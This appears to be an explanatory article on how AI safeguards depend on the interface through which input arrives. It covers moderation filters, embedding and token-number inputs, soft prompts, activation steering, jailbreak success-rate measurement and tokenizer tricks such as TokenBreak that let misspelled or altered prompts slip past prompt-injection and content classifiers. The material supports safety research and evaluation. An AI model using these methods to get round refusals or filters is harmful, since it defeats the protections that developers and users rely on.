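# AI safeguards that depend on how an attacker's input arrives

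## How an input reaches a model and where the safeguards stand

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps a model from producing content its developer has ruled out, such as working instructions for a weapon. Developers train models to decline some requests, and companies that run models on their own servers also filter inputs and outputs. Many of these safeguards rely on an interface assumption, the often unstated premise that every hostile input arrives by one route, usually a text box. This assumption is true when a person types into a chat website, only partly true when a service also accepts pictures, sound or raw numbers, and false when someone downloads the model and runs it at home.

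### The path of a request

A question typed into a hosted chat service reaches the company's server as plain text. On many services it goes first to a moderation model, a separate classifier that judges inputs or outputs and can block them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes such a system for the models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers score both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on four levels from safe to high. Optional classifiers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's rules. If a prompt scores too high, the service returns an error instead of an answer.

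The question about the moon passes, and the server puts it into a chat template. A chat model can only continue a sequence, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains, so the conversation has to become one. The template joins the operator's standing instructions, any earlier turns and the new message, separated by control markers that show who is speaking. The tokenizer then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and passes each one on as a number.

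Each token is next looked up in the embedding table, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Token number 512, for example, is replaced by row 512. A message of $n$ tokens becomes a grid of $n$ rows and $d$ columns, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, and the transformer layers receive only this grid. They use it to compute further vectors, called the model's internal activations, and finally a probability for every possible next token. The server picks one, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Output moderation checks the result. Microsoft's service withholds an answer that scores too high, or stops it midway if the text is already streaming to the user.

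Refusal training changes the model's weights (the numbers that define it) rather than adding a stage to this sequence. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The model learns this tendency, which is in its transformer layers, mostly from requests that arrive as ordinary text in the usual template.

Pictures and sound can enter at two places. Some systems first transcribe them with speech or text recognition software, and the transcript enters at the top like any other text. Schwarz (2025), in *Unvalidated Trust*, warns that later stages tend to accept such output without checking it again, a pattern Schwarz calls trust inheritance. Schwarz's experiments used only text, so for images and speech the warning rests on an argument about design rather than on measurements. In other systems an encoder, a network trained for the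 purpose, converts the picture or sound directly into vectors of length $d$. These enter just before the first transformer layer, skipping the tokenizer and the table look-up. *Prompt embeddings on Neuron*, part of AWS's documentation for Amazon's AI chips, lists a multimodal encoder as one typical source of vectors that a server can accept in place of token numbers. A text filter cannot examine these vectors, so a host that wants to moderate pictures needs a picture classifier.

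Much of this path disappears when someone runs open weights, which anyone can download, run and change.

| Stage | On a hosted service | With downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input moderation | Can reject the message | Absent unless the user installs it |
| Chat template | The host applies it | The user can alter it or leave it out |
| Tokenizer | The host runs it | The user can supply token numbers directly |
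| Embedding table | Fetches one vector per token | The user can supply other vectors |
| Transformer layers, with refusal training | Fixed | Present, and open to editing |
| Output moderation | Can withhold the answer | Absent unless the user installs it |

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the table that comes with a downloaded model, and its effects are in the weights, which anyone who downloads the model can change.

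### Access levels as nested sets

An access level is a statement of what an attacker can set. Five levels are enough to describe most attacks, and each contains the one before it:

- $X_1$: the standard token sequences, one for each text, exactly as the tokenizer produces them.
- $X_2$: all token sequences, including those the tokenizer would never produce.
- $X_3$: all sequences of embeddings, whether or not the vectors match any row of the table.
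- $X_4$: all of these, plus any values the attacker writes over the activations inside the layers.
- $X_5$: all of these, plus any change to the weights.

If we treat each token sequence as the vectors it fetches, then $X_1 \subset X_2 \subset X_3 \subset X_4 \subset X_5$. The set $X_2$ contains more than $X_1$ because a vocabulary holds both long and short pieces, so the same word can usually be put together in several ways, and the tokenizer picks only one. The set $X_3$ contains more than $X_2$ because nothing in the layers requires a vector to come from the table. According to *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, in the documentation of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, a model can also work on vectors that match no token it knows. A soft prompt, a sequence of embeddings found by optimization that need not match any text, is in $X_3$. An encoded image is too, but someone who can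 only upload pictures can reach only the vectors that the encoder can produce.

Policy documents more often use a coarser scale. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box (send queries, see outputs), grey-box (limited access to internals such as input embeddings, activations or token probabilities) and white-box (full access, including gradients and fine-tuning). This scale combines what a person can observe with what they can change. Seeing gradients, which show how a small change to an input would shift the output, makes it far faster to search the inputs a person can already submit, but does not add to them. Sources also differ on whether some changes count as input or tampering. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*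 (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) classifies altered embeddings as tampering, along with changed activations and weights, while vLLM treats embeddings as another input format.

A safeguard's claim takes the form "for every input in $X$, the output is acceptable", so it gets stronger as $X$ grows. If it is true for $X_3$, it is true for $X_1$, but the reverse does not follow, because a single bad input in the part of $X_3$ outside $X_1$ makes the larger claim false. For example, a filter might block one banned word by comparing token numbers with the word's standard sequence. If users can send only that word as text, the filter always catches it. Once they can send token numbers, they can build the word from smaller pieces, and the same filter misses it.

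The set of possible attacks can also grow while the input remains text. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) examined a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It passed every possible substring of a prompt to a second model, so any harmful instruction would be checked on its own. The guarantee assumed that the attacker needed a recognizably harmful instruction somewhere in the prompt. Schwinn and colleagues paired a bland instruction with an optimized string, and the target model gave a harmful answer although the second model flagged neither part. They presented this as a demonstration on one example, not a full evaluation, and the models are now old. Their general rule, that a defence tested under narrower conditions is more likely to break when those conditions loosen, is still useful.

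### Enforced and assumed interfaces

A host can make a claim about a safeguard true by shrinking $X$, if the claim fails only on the larger set. A server that accepts only text confines its users to $X_1$. A safeguard that works on $X_1$ is then good enough against those users, as long as the server keeps this rule and the weights stay private. This is a legitimate security boundary, like requiring users to log in to a database. A text filter on such a service is still useful even if a soft prompt could get past it, because no user can send a soft prompt.

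The boundary depends on how each server is configured, though. In vLLM, embedding input is off until the operator turns it on, and the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the engine. The documentation does not mention harmful content, so an operator who solved the crashes might see no further reason for caution. According to NVIDIA, which publishes serving software built on vLLM, the front end checks the encoding and size of a request containing embeddings, tokenization is skipped, and the vectors bypass the embedding table and go straight to the transformer. Hosts have ordinary reasons to accept embeddings, and NVIDIA's guide to a related product mentions caching and privacy. A customer can convert a confidential prompt into embeddings before sending it, but the host then has no text to filter.

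Some hosted services have partial gaps. The older text-completion interface in OpenAI's *Create completion* takes a prompt as text or as an array of token numbers, which puts it at $X_2$. Its documentation names three older models. The interface can still cut an answer short when a content filter flags it, so one check does not depend on the input format. On Azure, the gap is in the moderation. Microsoft exempts audio models such as Whisper, a speech recognizer, from the content filter, though a transcript sent on to a chat model would go through the text filter there. Microsoft also says that if the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, with an error notice in the response that the developer has to look for. An enforced interface does not close that second gap.

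An assumed interface is one that nobody enforces, or that is enforced somewhere other than where the safeguard is used. Recent defence papers tend to state the assumption plainly. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which rewrites prompts before they reach the model, excludes threats that bypass the prompt layer, such as fine-tuning. *SRD-GUARD* (2026) considers an adversary who works only through the public interface, and *DoubtProbe* (2026) one who can send only text. All three make legitimate claims about a limited set of threats, but those claims no longer apply if someone puts the same defence in front of a model that accepts images, or if someone quotes the results as though they described the model itself.

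That second slip is easy to make with benchmarks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that sets benchmarks. MLCommons chose models with open weights so that it could keep control of its test prompts and avoid terms of service that forbid attacks. The tests used only single text prompts and excluded images, multi-turn conversations and changes to weights. The results therefore describe the models as text services, and single text prompts are the weakest attack available to someone who has downloaded one. Developers have left the same gap in their own testing. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3, both released with open weights, did not include tampering.

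### Attack success rate

Researchers usually test a safeguard by attacking it and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. No number of failed attacks can prove a claim about every input in $X$, though a single success disproves it. Che and colleagues note that there are far more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe, so the worst behaviour a tester finds is only a lower bound on how badly the model can behave.

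The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Maple and colleagues count the share of individual responses that break the rules. Many other studies count a request as a success if any of $K$ responses does. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which $p$ is 1%. Over 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 60%, although no single attempt is more effective. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) identifies a published comparison on Llama 2 that depended on this effect. One attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31, but the first was scored on the best of 392 responses per request and the second on a single response. With a 1% chance of success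 per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

Repeating an unmodified request can succeed almost as often as using a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 such requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and reached a success rate of 0.83. In an earlier study with a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88. Part of the 0.83 comes from the test set, which included questions that hardly anyone would call harmful, and the earlier study recorded 0.31 for the same model on a single attempt. Nguyen and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because their Llama 2 model answered none of 50 harmful requests when asked once. When asked 100 times, it gave at least one answer that a language-model judge accepted as harmful for half of the requests. They suggest that training had made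 harmful answers rare but still possible, though they leave open how much incoherent text the judge counted as a success.

The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success even more than the attempts do. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data and gave them to three small models. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases put the attack's success rate at 96.0%, a trained classifier put it at 62.7%, and a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing put it at 2.7%. Of the 50 final answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English, with no refusal phrase and no help. The judge also matters in conversations of several turns, because a model may decline the last request after giving away useful parts of the answer earlier. In *MT-JailBench* (2026), measured success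 fell when three judges had to agree, and it fell most for the attacks whose original judges were lenient.

Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of judge error into a formula. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

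In one example, two systems both have a true success rate of 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The systems still appear to score 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between them. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and each request is tried 100 independent times, it will record at least one "success" for about 87% of requests, even if the model gives only harmless answers.

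In the MLCommons benchmark, unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but these figures are uncertain. On a set of 859 answers labelled by people, the automated judge missed 16.4% of the hazardous ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. By the formula, a judge with those error rates would report at least 37.9% for any model, even a perfectly safe one. The measured 18.65% is about half that, so the judge's error rate on the benchmark's own answers must have been quite different, and nobody has published it. Maple and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as precise, and they withheld each model's results by type of harm because they could not attach reliable margins of error. They also failed to reproduce some published success rates, partly because the original studies defined success differently. Some counted any answer that was not a refusal,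 while others required an answer that fulfilled the harmful purpose.

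## Why vectors can do more than text

An attacker who can send embeddings can use vectors that match no token. These vastly outnumber the tokens, but they need not give the attacker anything new, since many of them might lead to the same answers. Since 2025, researchers have measured how much information a single vector can carry. They have also proved theorems about which outputs vectors can produce and about internal states that no text can produce.

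### How much fits into one vector

The Llama 3 family of models has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Picking one of them takes $\log_2 128{,}256$, or about 17, bits of information. Inside Llama-3.2-1B, a small member of the family, the chosen token becomes a vector of 2,048 numbers. If each number has 16 bits, the vector has room for 32,768 bits. Dividing one figure by the other gives the number of tokens that a single vector could in principle encode:

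$$\frac{2048 \times 16}{\log_2 128{,}256} \approx 1931.$$

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) made this calculation in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, then tested how much of that capacity a model can use. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained one vector for each text. They put the vector in front of the text and adjusted it by gradient descent, a method that improves a set of numbers in many small steps, until the model predicted the text token by token. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model with longer vectors, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens from one vector, and Llama-3.2-1B up to 512. With 16 vectors, the smaller model reached 7,168 tokens, or 448 per vector.

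Memorized training data does not explain these results, because fan fiction published online after October 2024 worked as well as old books. Random words were harder, with limits of 792 tokens for the larger model and 316 for the smaller one. Ordinary prose is partly predictable, so the vector has to supply only what the model would not predict without it. With this method, Llama-3.2-1B got about 2,120 bits from its vector for passages from books, roughly 6% of the theoretical maximum of 32,768.

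The 1,568 figure also depends on lenient scoring. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as stored if the model got more than 99% of its tokens right, and they supplied the correct preceding text at every step. When a model generates freely, one wrong token near the start can make everything after it wrong. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 1,568-token test on Llama-3.1-8B and found that accuracy was 99.96% with the correct text supplied and about 40% in free generation. Results varied so widely around the 40% average that most texts must have either come out nearly whole or failed almost at once.

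Their own method starts with a single token and adjusts the vector until the model reproduces it exactly. It then adds the next token, continues from the vector it already has, and stops when it can't get a perfect result within a fixed amount of computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, this stored an average of 1,438 tokens (standard deviation 380), all of which the model reproduced correctly in free generation. A variant that searched through fewer dimensions reached 1,697. The earlier claim about capacity therefore holds under a much stricter test.

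A model can't use these vectors the way it uses the text they encode. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, placing a vector in front of the original text, which the model could still read. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. On a test that required written answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector in the same position did little harm. The damage came from the early layers. When the researchers stopped those layers from attending to the vector, the model's reasoning recovered, but it could no longer reproduce the text. They conclude that the vector triggers a fixed behavior in the model instead of giving it information.

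This capacity matters to a host that filters text because an attacker can fit a document of well over a thousand tokens into the space of one token. Blocking known vectors would not help much, since separate searches for the same text produced vectors almost at right angles to each other. However, these results only concern text the attacker already has, and getting a model to repeat a document is much less dangerous than getting it to produce one the attacker could not write.

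### Outputs that some vector can reach

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. If a language model is surjective, every harmful output can be produced by some input, however the developer trained the model. Jiang and Haghtalab (*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, 2025) proved that the transformer layers in most current language models are surjective, provided the attacker can choose any vectors as input.

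Their proof relies on pre-layer normalization, a standard design in which each block rescales its input to a limited size, computes something from the rescaled version, and adds the result to the original input. If $x$ is the input, $\mathrm{LN}$ the rescaling and $f$ the computation, the block's output is

$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Because the rescaled input is never larger than a fixed size, $f$ can never add more than some maximum amount $M$. Now take any target output $y$. An input that produces it has to satisfy

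$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The right-hand side is never longer than $\|y\| + M$, so it maps the ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that maps a ball into itself has at least one fixed point, and that point is the input we want. A chain of surjective blocks is surjective, so the result extends to the whole stack of layers.

The proof needs $f$ to be continuous and makes no other demand on it. Safety training changes $f$, and so changes which input leads to a given output, but it cannot leave an output with no input at all. Without the normalization and the added input, the same components often fail:

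| Component | Does it reach every output? |
|---|---|
| Any continuous block with pre-layer normalization | Yes |
| Retention, a simplified form of attention | Almost always, apart from exceptions with probability zero |
| Standard attention alone | No, for a substantial share of possible weights |
| Two-layer perceptron alone, with common activation functions | No, for a substantial share of possible weights |

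A perceptron, a simple network that processes each position separately, can be unable to produce certain outputs from any input. One common version replaces every negative intermediate value with zero. If all the weights leading to one output number are positive, that number can never fall below a fixed value. These limits offer little protection in practice, because a typical transformer uses pre-layer normalization with both its attention and its perceptrons.

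Surjectivity is a weak property. A program that copies its input is surjective but not dangerous. Language models also give every token some probability, so they could already produce any text by luck. Jiang and Haghtalab show that control is possible too. For most tokens (those whose embedding points in a sufficiently distinct direction), some input makes the model choose that token with near certainty.

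The theorem also assumes that the attacker chooses the input vector at every position where the model produces an output. In a chat, the attacker sets only the prompt, and the model continues from its own words. Jiang and Haghtalab made the same assumption when they tested the theorem on GPT-2, a much older model. They chose 20 sentences from 2025 newspaper articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. Gradient descent found input vectors that produced all 45, taking about ten seconds per token.

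For generation of that kind, Jiang and Haghtalab proved a negative result. Every layer adds a limited amount to the vector at each position, so the whole stack can move it by at most some constant $C$. Suppose the model's first output vector, $b_1$, becomes its next input, and the output of that second step is $b_2$. Then

$$\|b_2 - b_1\| \le C,$$

and no prompt can produce a pair of outputs further apart than this. Real chat models turn $b_1$ into a token and look up that token's embedding before they continue, so this result does not settle what they can generate either. Nor does the lack of a guarantee amount to a safeguard. In Tarasov and colleagues' experiments, a single vector at the start was enough to fix more than a thousand tokens of free generation.

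Brouwer's theorem proves that an input exists but gives no method for finding it, and the search could be hopelessly slow in the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab find little reassurance in this, since an attacker needs to succeed only in some cases. The more serious obstacle is that an attacker aiming for a particular set of weapon instructions must already have them. Many attacks avoid this problem by aiming only for an agreeable opening sentence, which contains nothing secret, and letting the model continue from there. The rest then depends on what the model learned in training. The obstacle is smaller in robotics, where an attacker may know exactly which harmful movement to aim for. Jiang and Haghtalab show that one widely used design for robot controllers is almost always surjective, even though it takes its earlier actions as input.

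Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any text prompt of reasonable length can make a given transformer perform a given task. Anyone can check a proposed prompt quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. This is true even when the task is a single question with a single desired answer. Because the result concerns the worst case, it does not show that any particular model is hard to attack. Vectors still have a practical advantage because gradient descent can adjust them by tiny amounts, while a text can change only by whole tokens.

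### Internal states that no prompt produces

An attacker with still more access can skip the input and write to the model's activations. In activation steering, a researcher adds a fixed vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model runs. This vector is commonly the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. Subtracting it often makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse. Researchers have sometimes treated such results as evidence that refusals are fragile for ordinary users too.

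Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, tested this inference by asking whether any text prompt could put the model in the same internal state as steering does. They proved that almost surely none can. Their argument starts from the fact that a finite vocabulary and a limited prompt length allow only finitely many prompts. Even with no limit on length, the prompts would be countable, meaning they could be listed one by one. At a chosen layer and position, each prompt gives one point in a continuous space of activations. Together these points have zero volume, so almost every point in the space corresponds to no prompt.

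Steering might still land on one of the points by accident. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues rely on a theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that language models are almost surely injective, which means that two different prompts never give the same activations. For any two different prompts, let $h(\Theta)$ be the squared distance between their activations when the model has weights $\Theta$. For common designs, $h$ is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw hits with probability zero. Some choices of weights separate the two prompts, so $h$ is not zero everywhere. The random weights a model starts with therefore almost surely separate the prompts, and Nikolaou and colleagues showed that training for a finite number of steps does not undo this.

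Mishra and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a steered model. If $r$ is the activation before the steering vector $v$ is added, and $r'$ is what some other prompt produces, the two can match only when

$$\|r' - (r + v)\|^2 = 0.$$

This expression is again real-analytic and not zero everywhere, so a match has probability zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair matches is also zero. Real steering vectors are not random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues constructed example weights for which no match occurs, which is enough for the argument about real-analytic functions. An attacker could choose $v$ so that one position matches another prompt, but then the next position would almost surely differ.

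The researchers also searched for text prompts that would produce the same activations as steering in three small models, using ten harmful requests and ten prompts for steering the model towards an "evil" persona. An algorithm that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time. When the researchers picked the nearest tokens instead, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

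The theorem covers only exact matches between real numbers, but computers round their numbers. The proof leaves out the coarser rounding that many people use to run models with fewer computing resources, although an experiment with one such model gave similar results. The theorem's exclusion of near matches is a bigger limitation. The proof implies that adding a random vector a billionth of the usual size would put a model in a state that no prompt produces, but the model's answers would almost certainly stay the same. The lack of an exact match is therefore weak evidence that text cannot cause the same behaviour.

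### From a weakness to vectors to a weakness to text

A comparison by Mishra and colleagues shows that a model can resist a text attack and still be vulnerable to steering. They tested steering and a simple text attack, which controls how the model's reply begins, on 572 harmful requests. On the standard Llama-3-8B chat model, the text attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering 99.0%. On a version whose refusal training had included deliberate disturbances to its activations, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91.0% of the time. The judge only looked for refusal phrases, which Nguyen and colleagues found can greatly overstate success. A model that resists one text attack may also be vulnerable to another.

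Text can also produce the same behaviour as steering, but with different activations inside the model. Mishra and colleagues filled prompts with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B began to comply, but its activations moved further from those produced by steering.

A more direct test came from a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched by computer for text suffixes that would bring a model's activations close to those of a steered model. One steering vector made models answer in German, and another stopped them from refusing. The German suffixes worked on 87% to 100% of 30 prompts across four small models. For refusal, Akar used 22 harmful requests and two judges, a search for refusal phrases and a stricter trained classifier. On Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model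 from Google, the results were:

| Behaviour and judge | Steering vector | Text suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Avoids refusal phrases | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Gives a harmful answer, by the classifier | 50.0% | 27.3% |

So an approximate match was enough to get German, even though an exact one almost surely does not exist. But German is an easy case, because a user can ask for it and no safeguard blocks it. On refusal, the suffix was better than the vector at removing refusal wording but much worse at getting real help. Some of the low score comes from the vector itself, which got a harmful answer only half the time. On Qwen3-1.7B, another small model, the suffixes reached 40.9% by the classifier, less than the 50.0% Akar got from an established text attack that does not use steering. Without any suffix, the rates for the four models were between 4.5% and 13.6%.

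Akar also optimized vectors directly instead of text, which shows how much the restriction to tokens weakens the attack. With a weaker steering target, 20 free vectors made Gemma-2-2B answer in German 96.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for text suffixes of the same length. When Akar replaced each vector with the nearest real token, the model gave no German answers. An attacker therefore cannot simply translate a soft prompt into text and has to search separately for text that works.

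That search requires access to the model's internals, but using the finished suffix does not. A company that keeps its weights private is exposed only if a suffix found on an open model also works on the company's model. In Akar's tests, such transfer was rare for refusal. A single suffix trained on many requests to Gemma-2-2B worked on 31.8% of new requests to the same model and on none to the larger Gemma-2-9B. The samples and models were small, so these results don't rule out better transfer elsewhere.

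A successful attack with vectors is therefore a good reason to look for a text attack, but it does not show that one exists. Che and colleagues found that models more vulnerable to one kind of attack tend to be more vulnerable to the other, as discussed in the section on removing dangerous knowledge. A separate section covers measured attacks on embeddings.

### What soft prompts cannot do

A soft prompt leaves the weights as they are, and this limits what it can achieve. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, studied the limit with coin flips, where they could calculate the best possible prediction exactly. They trained small networks on sequences from coins with every possible bias, from always tails to always heads. The ideal predictor for this training data estimates the chance of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ flips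 as

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}.$$

They then tried to adapt the trained networks to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, using only a short prefix. A text prefix here is a list of made-up flips. With six flips, the formula can give 12.5% or 25% but not 20%, and real flips soon outweigh the made-up ones. A prefix of six free vectors did better than the best of all 64 possible six-flip prefixes, and its predictions were almost ideal.

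Soft prompts failed when the target was a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with 80%. An ideal predictor starts with both values possible and settles on one after a few flips. But the networks had learned to treat every bias as equally likely. From that starting point, seeing flips can only concentrate a predictor's expectations around one value, so no prefix of flips can make it expect a mixture of the two coins. This argument strictly covers only text prefixes and an ideal predictor. Soft prompts might have avoided the limit because they push a network into unusual internal states, but in the experiments they improved the predictions without reaching the ideal. Some methods that changed the weights did reach it.

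Genewein and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Petrov and colleagues that soft prompts can bring out skills a model already has but cannot teach it new ones. The rule does not hold perfectly, because in the coin experiments soft prompts also made some untrained networks predict well. The experiments also used tiny networks, and nobody has established where the limit lies for a large language model.

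Text prompts are more limited still. Yu and colleagues proved that for some sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights can be made to give every possible set of answers just by changing a prompt of reasonable length. This is plausible because a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows only $V^L$ prompts of length $L$, and a long enough list of questions has more possible sets of answers than that. Yu and colleagues contrast this with earlier proofs that soft prompts can make some transformers memorize any finite set of examples. A particular trained model may not be one of those transformers, and the coin networks were not flexible enough even for two coins.

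A soft prompt is well suited to getting past a refusal, because the model can already produce the answer. It is less likely to supply knowledge that was never in the training data. An attacker who holds the weights can try to add that knowledge by further training.

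## Tokenizers: when a filter and a model read the same text differently

An attacker who can only type text cannot send free vectors, but can still exploit how tokenizers work. A service's moderation model and chat model often have different tokenizers and training, so the moderation model may classify a harmful message as harmless even though the chat model can understand it.

### Three ways to cut up a word

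Most current chat models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with a vocabulary of single characters. A training program finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large collection of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. To tokenize a new word, BPE splits it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

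WordPiece, which Google developed for its BERT model, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it selects merges by how much they improve a statistical model of the text, not just by how frequent they are. It splits a new word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches the beginning, then repeats this on the rest of the word.

Unigram works in the opposite direction. It starts with a very large vocabulary and removes the entries that matter least. Each remaining token $v$ has a probability $p(v)$ based on how often it occurs, and the tokenizer picks the split of the word that maximizes

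$$p(v_1)\,p(v_2)\cdots p(v_m).$$

The word "instructions" is common enough to be a single token under all three methods. Evans, Schulz and Yeung (2025), in *The TokenBreak Attack*, put one letter in front of it and compared the results:

| Method | Tokens for "finstructions" |
|---|---|
| BPE | fin, struct, ions |
| WordPiece | fins, truct, ions |
| Unigram | f, instructions |

When splitting "finstructions", BPE joins "f", "i" and "n" because those letters often occur together, and WordPiece picks "fins" because it is the longest match at the start. Unigram compares ways of splitting the whole word and chooses "f" plus "instructions", because a stray letter and a common word are more probable than three fragments.

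### Classifiers that miss a misspelled word

If a classifier has learned to treat the token "instructions" as a warning sign, it may miss the misspelled version, which a person would still understand. Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, measured how often this happens. The three work at HiddenLayer, an AI security company. They took nine public classifiers, one for each combination of three tasks and three tokenizers, and ran 1,000 samples through each. One of the tasks was to detect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model is processing for somebody else. Whenever a classifier caught a sample, a program tried adding single letters to the front of the most suspicious words. These are the shares of caught samples that then got through:

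| Task | BPE | WordPiece | Unigram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2.1% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Spam | 4.3% | 78.9% | 0% |
| Toxic comments | 25.3% | 76.1% | 0% |

The BPE classifiers all belonged to the RoBERTa family, the WordPiece ones to BERT or DistilBERT, and the Unigram ones to DeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa. Since a model's family usually determines its tokenizer, an attacker who knows the family can guess whether the attack will work.

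The zeros in the last column can mislead, because the Unigram classifier for prompt injection caught only 35.6% of the samples even before the attack. The WordPiece classifier caught 58.8% before the attack and about 52% after it, so it remained the better detector. For spam, Unigram did better under attack, catching 99.8% against about 21% for WordPiece. The attack also only adds letters to the front of words, which Unigram handles well. Schulz and colleagues mention a different attack, by Chester, that targets Unigram tokenizers, though chat models often can't interpret the text it produces.

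There is little evidence that chat models understand the misspelled text. It consists of a few examples, including two prompts given to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. One prompt asked for a password, and the model declined with and without the extra letter. The experiment therefore showed that the filter could fail, but not that the failure led to harm.

Schulz and colleagues recommend choosing a classifier that uses a Unigram tokenizer. Where that is impractical, they put a Unigram tokenizer in front of the classifier's existing one. The Unigram tokenizer splits the text, then a small program looks up each piece in the classifier's own vocabulary and splits any missing piece further. Across the six BPE and WordPiece classifiers, the attack's average success rate fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. Most of the drop came from the WordPiece classifiers. Success against the WordPiece spam classifier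 fell from 78.9% to 29.7%, while success against the BPE spam classifier barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.1%. The researchers did not measure whether the extra step causes more false alarms on harmless text.

A Unigram tokenizer also gives little protection against more unusual changes to the characters. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch et al., 2025) tested six detectors against twelve such changes, including look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed text. Meta's Prompt Guard, which is built on a DeBERTa model with a Unigram tokenizer, caught 99.85% of the unmodified prompt injections but missed 70.44% of the altered ones on average. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield missed 71.98% of the altered ones, but it had also missed about 41% of the originals.

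Training seems to matter more than the tokenizer here. Two Protect AI detectors share the same DeBERTa base, yet altered injections got past the older one 77.32% of the time and the newer one 20.26%. Prompt Guard was also much better at resisting misspellings and synonyms, which got past it only 2.76% of the time. Hackett and colleagues suggest that detectors fail on strange characters because their training data lacked them, while the chat model's much broader data included them. They checked that altered prompts still worked on a chat model, but say this needs more rigorous measurement.

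### One text, many token sequences

An attacker who controls token numbers can leave the text exactly as it is and change only how it is divided. A string of $n$ characters has $n-1$ gaps between them, and each gap can be a boundary or not, so there are at most

$$2^{n-1}$$

ways to divide it. The true number is smaller, because some pieces are not in the vocabulary, but it still grows exponentially. For a sentence of 100 characters the upper limit is about $6 \times 10^{29}$. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, give the example of "penguin", which the Llama 3 tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The pieces "peng" and "uin" are also in the vocabulary and spell the same word.

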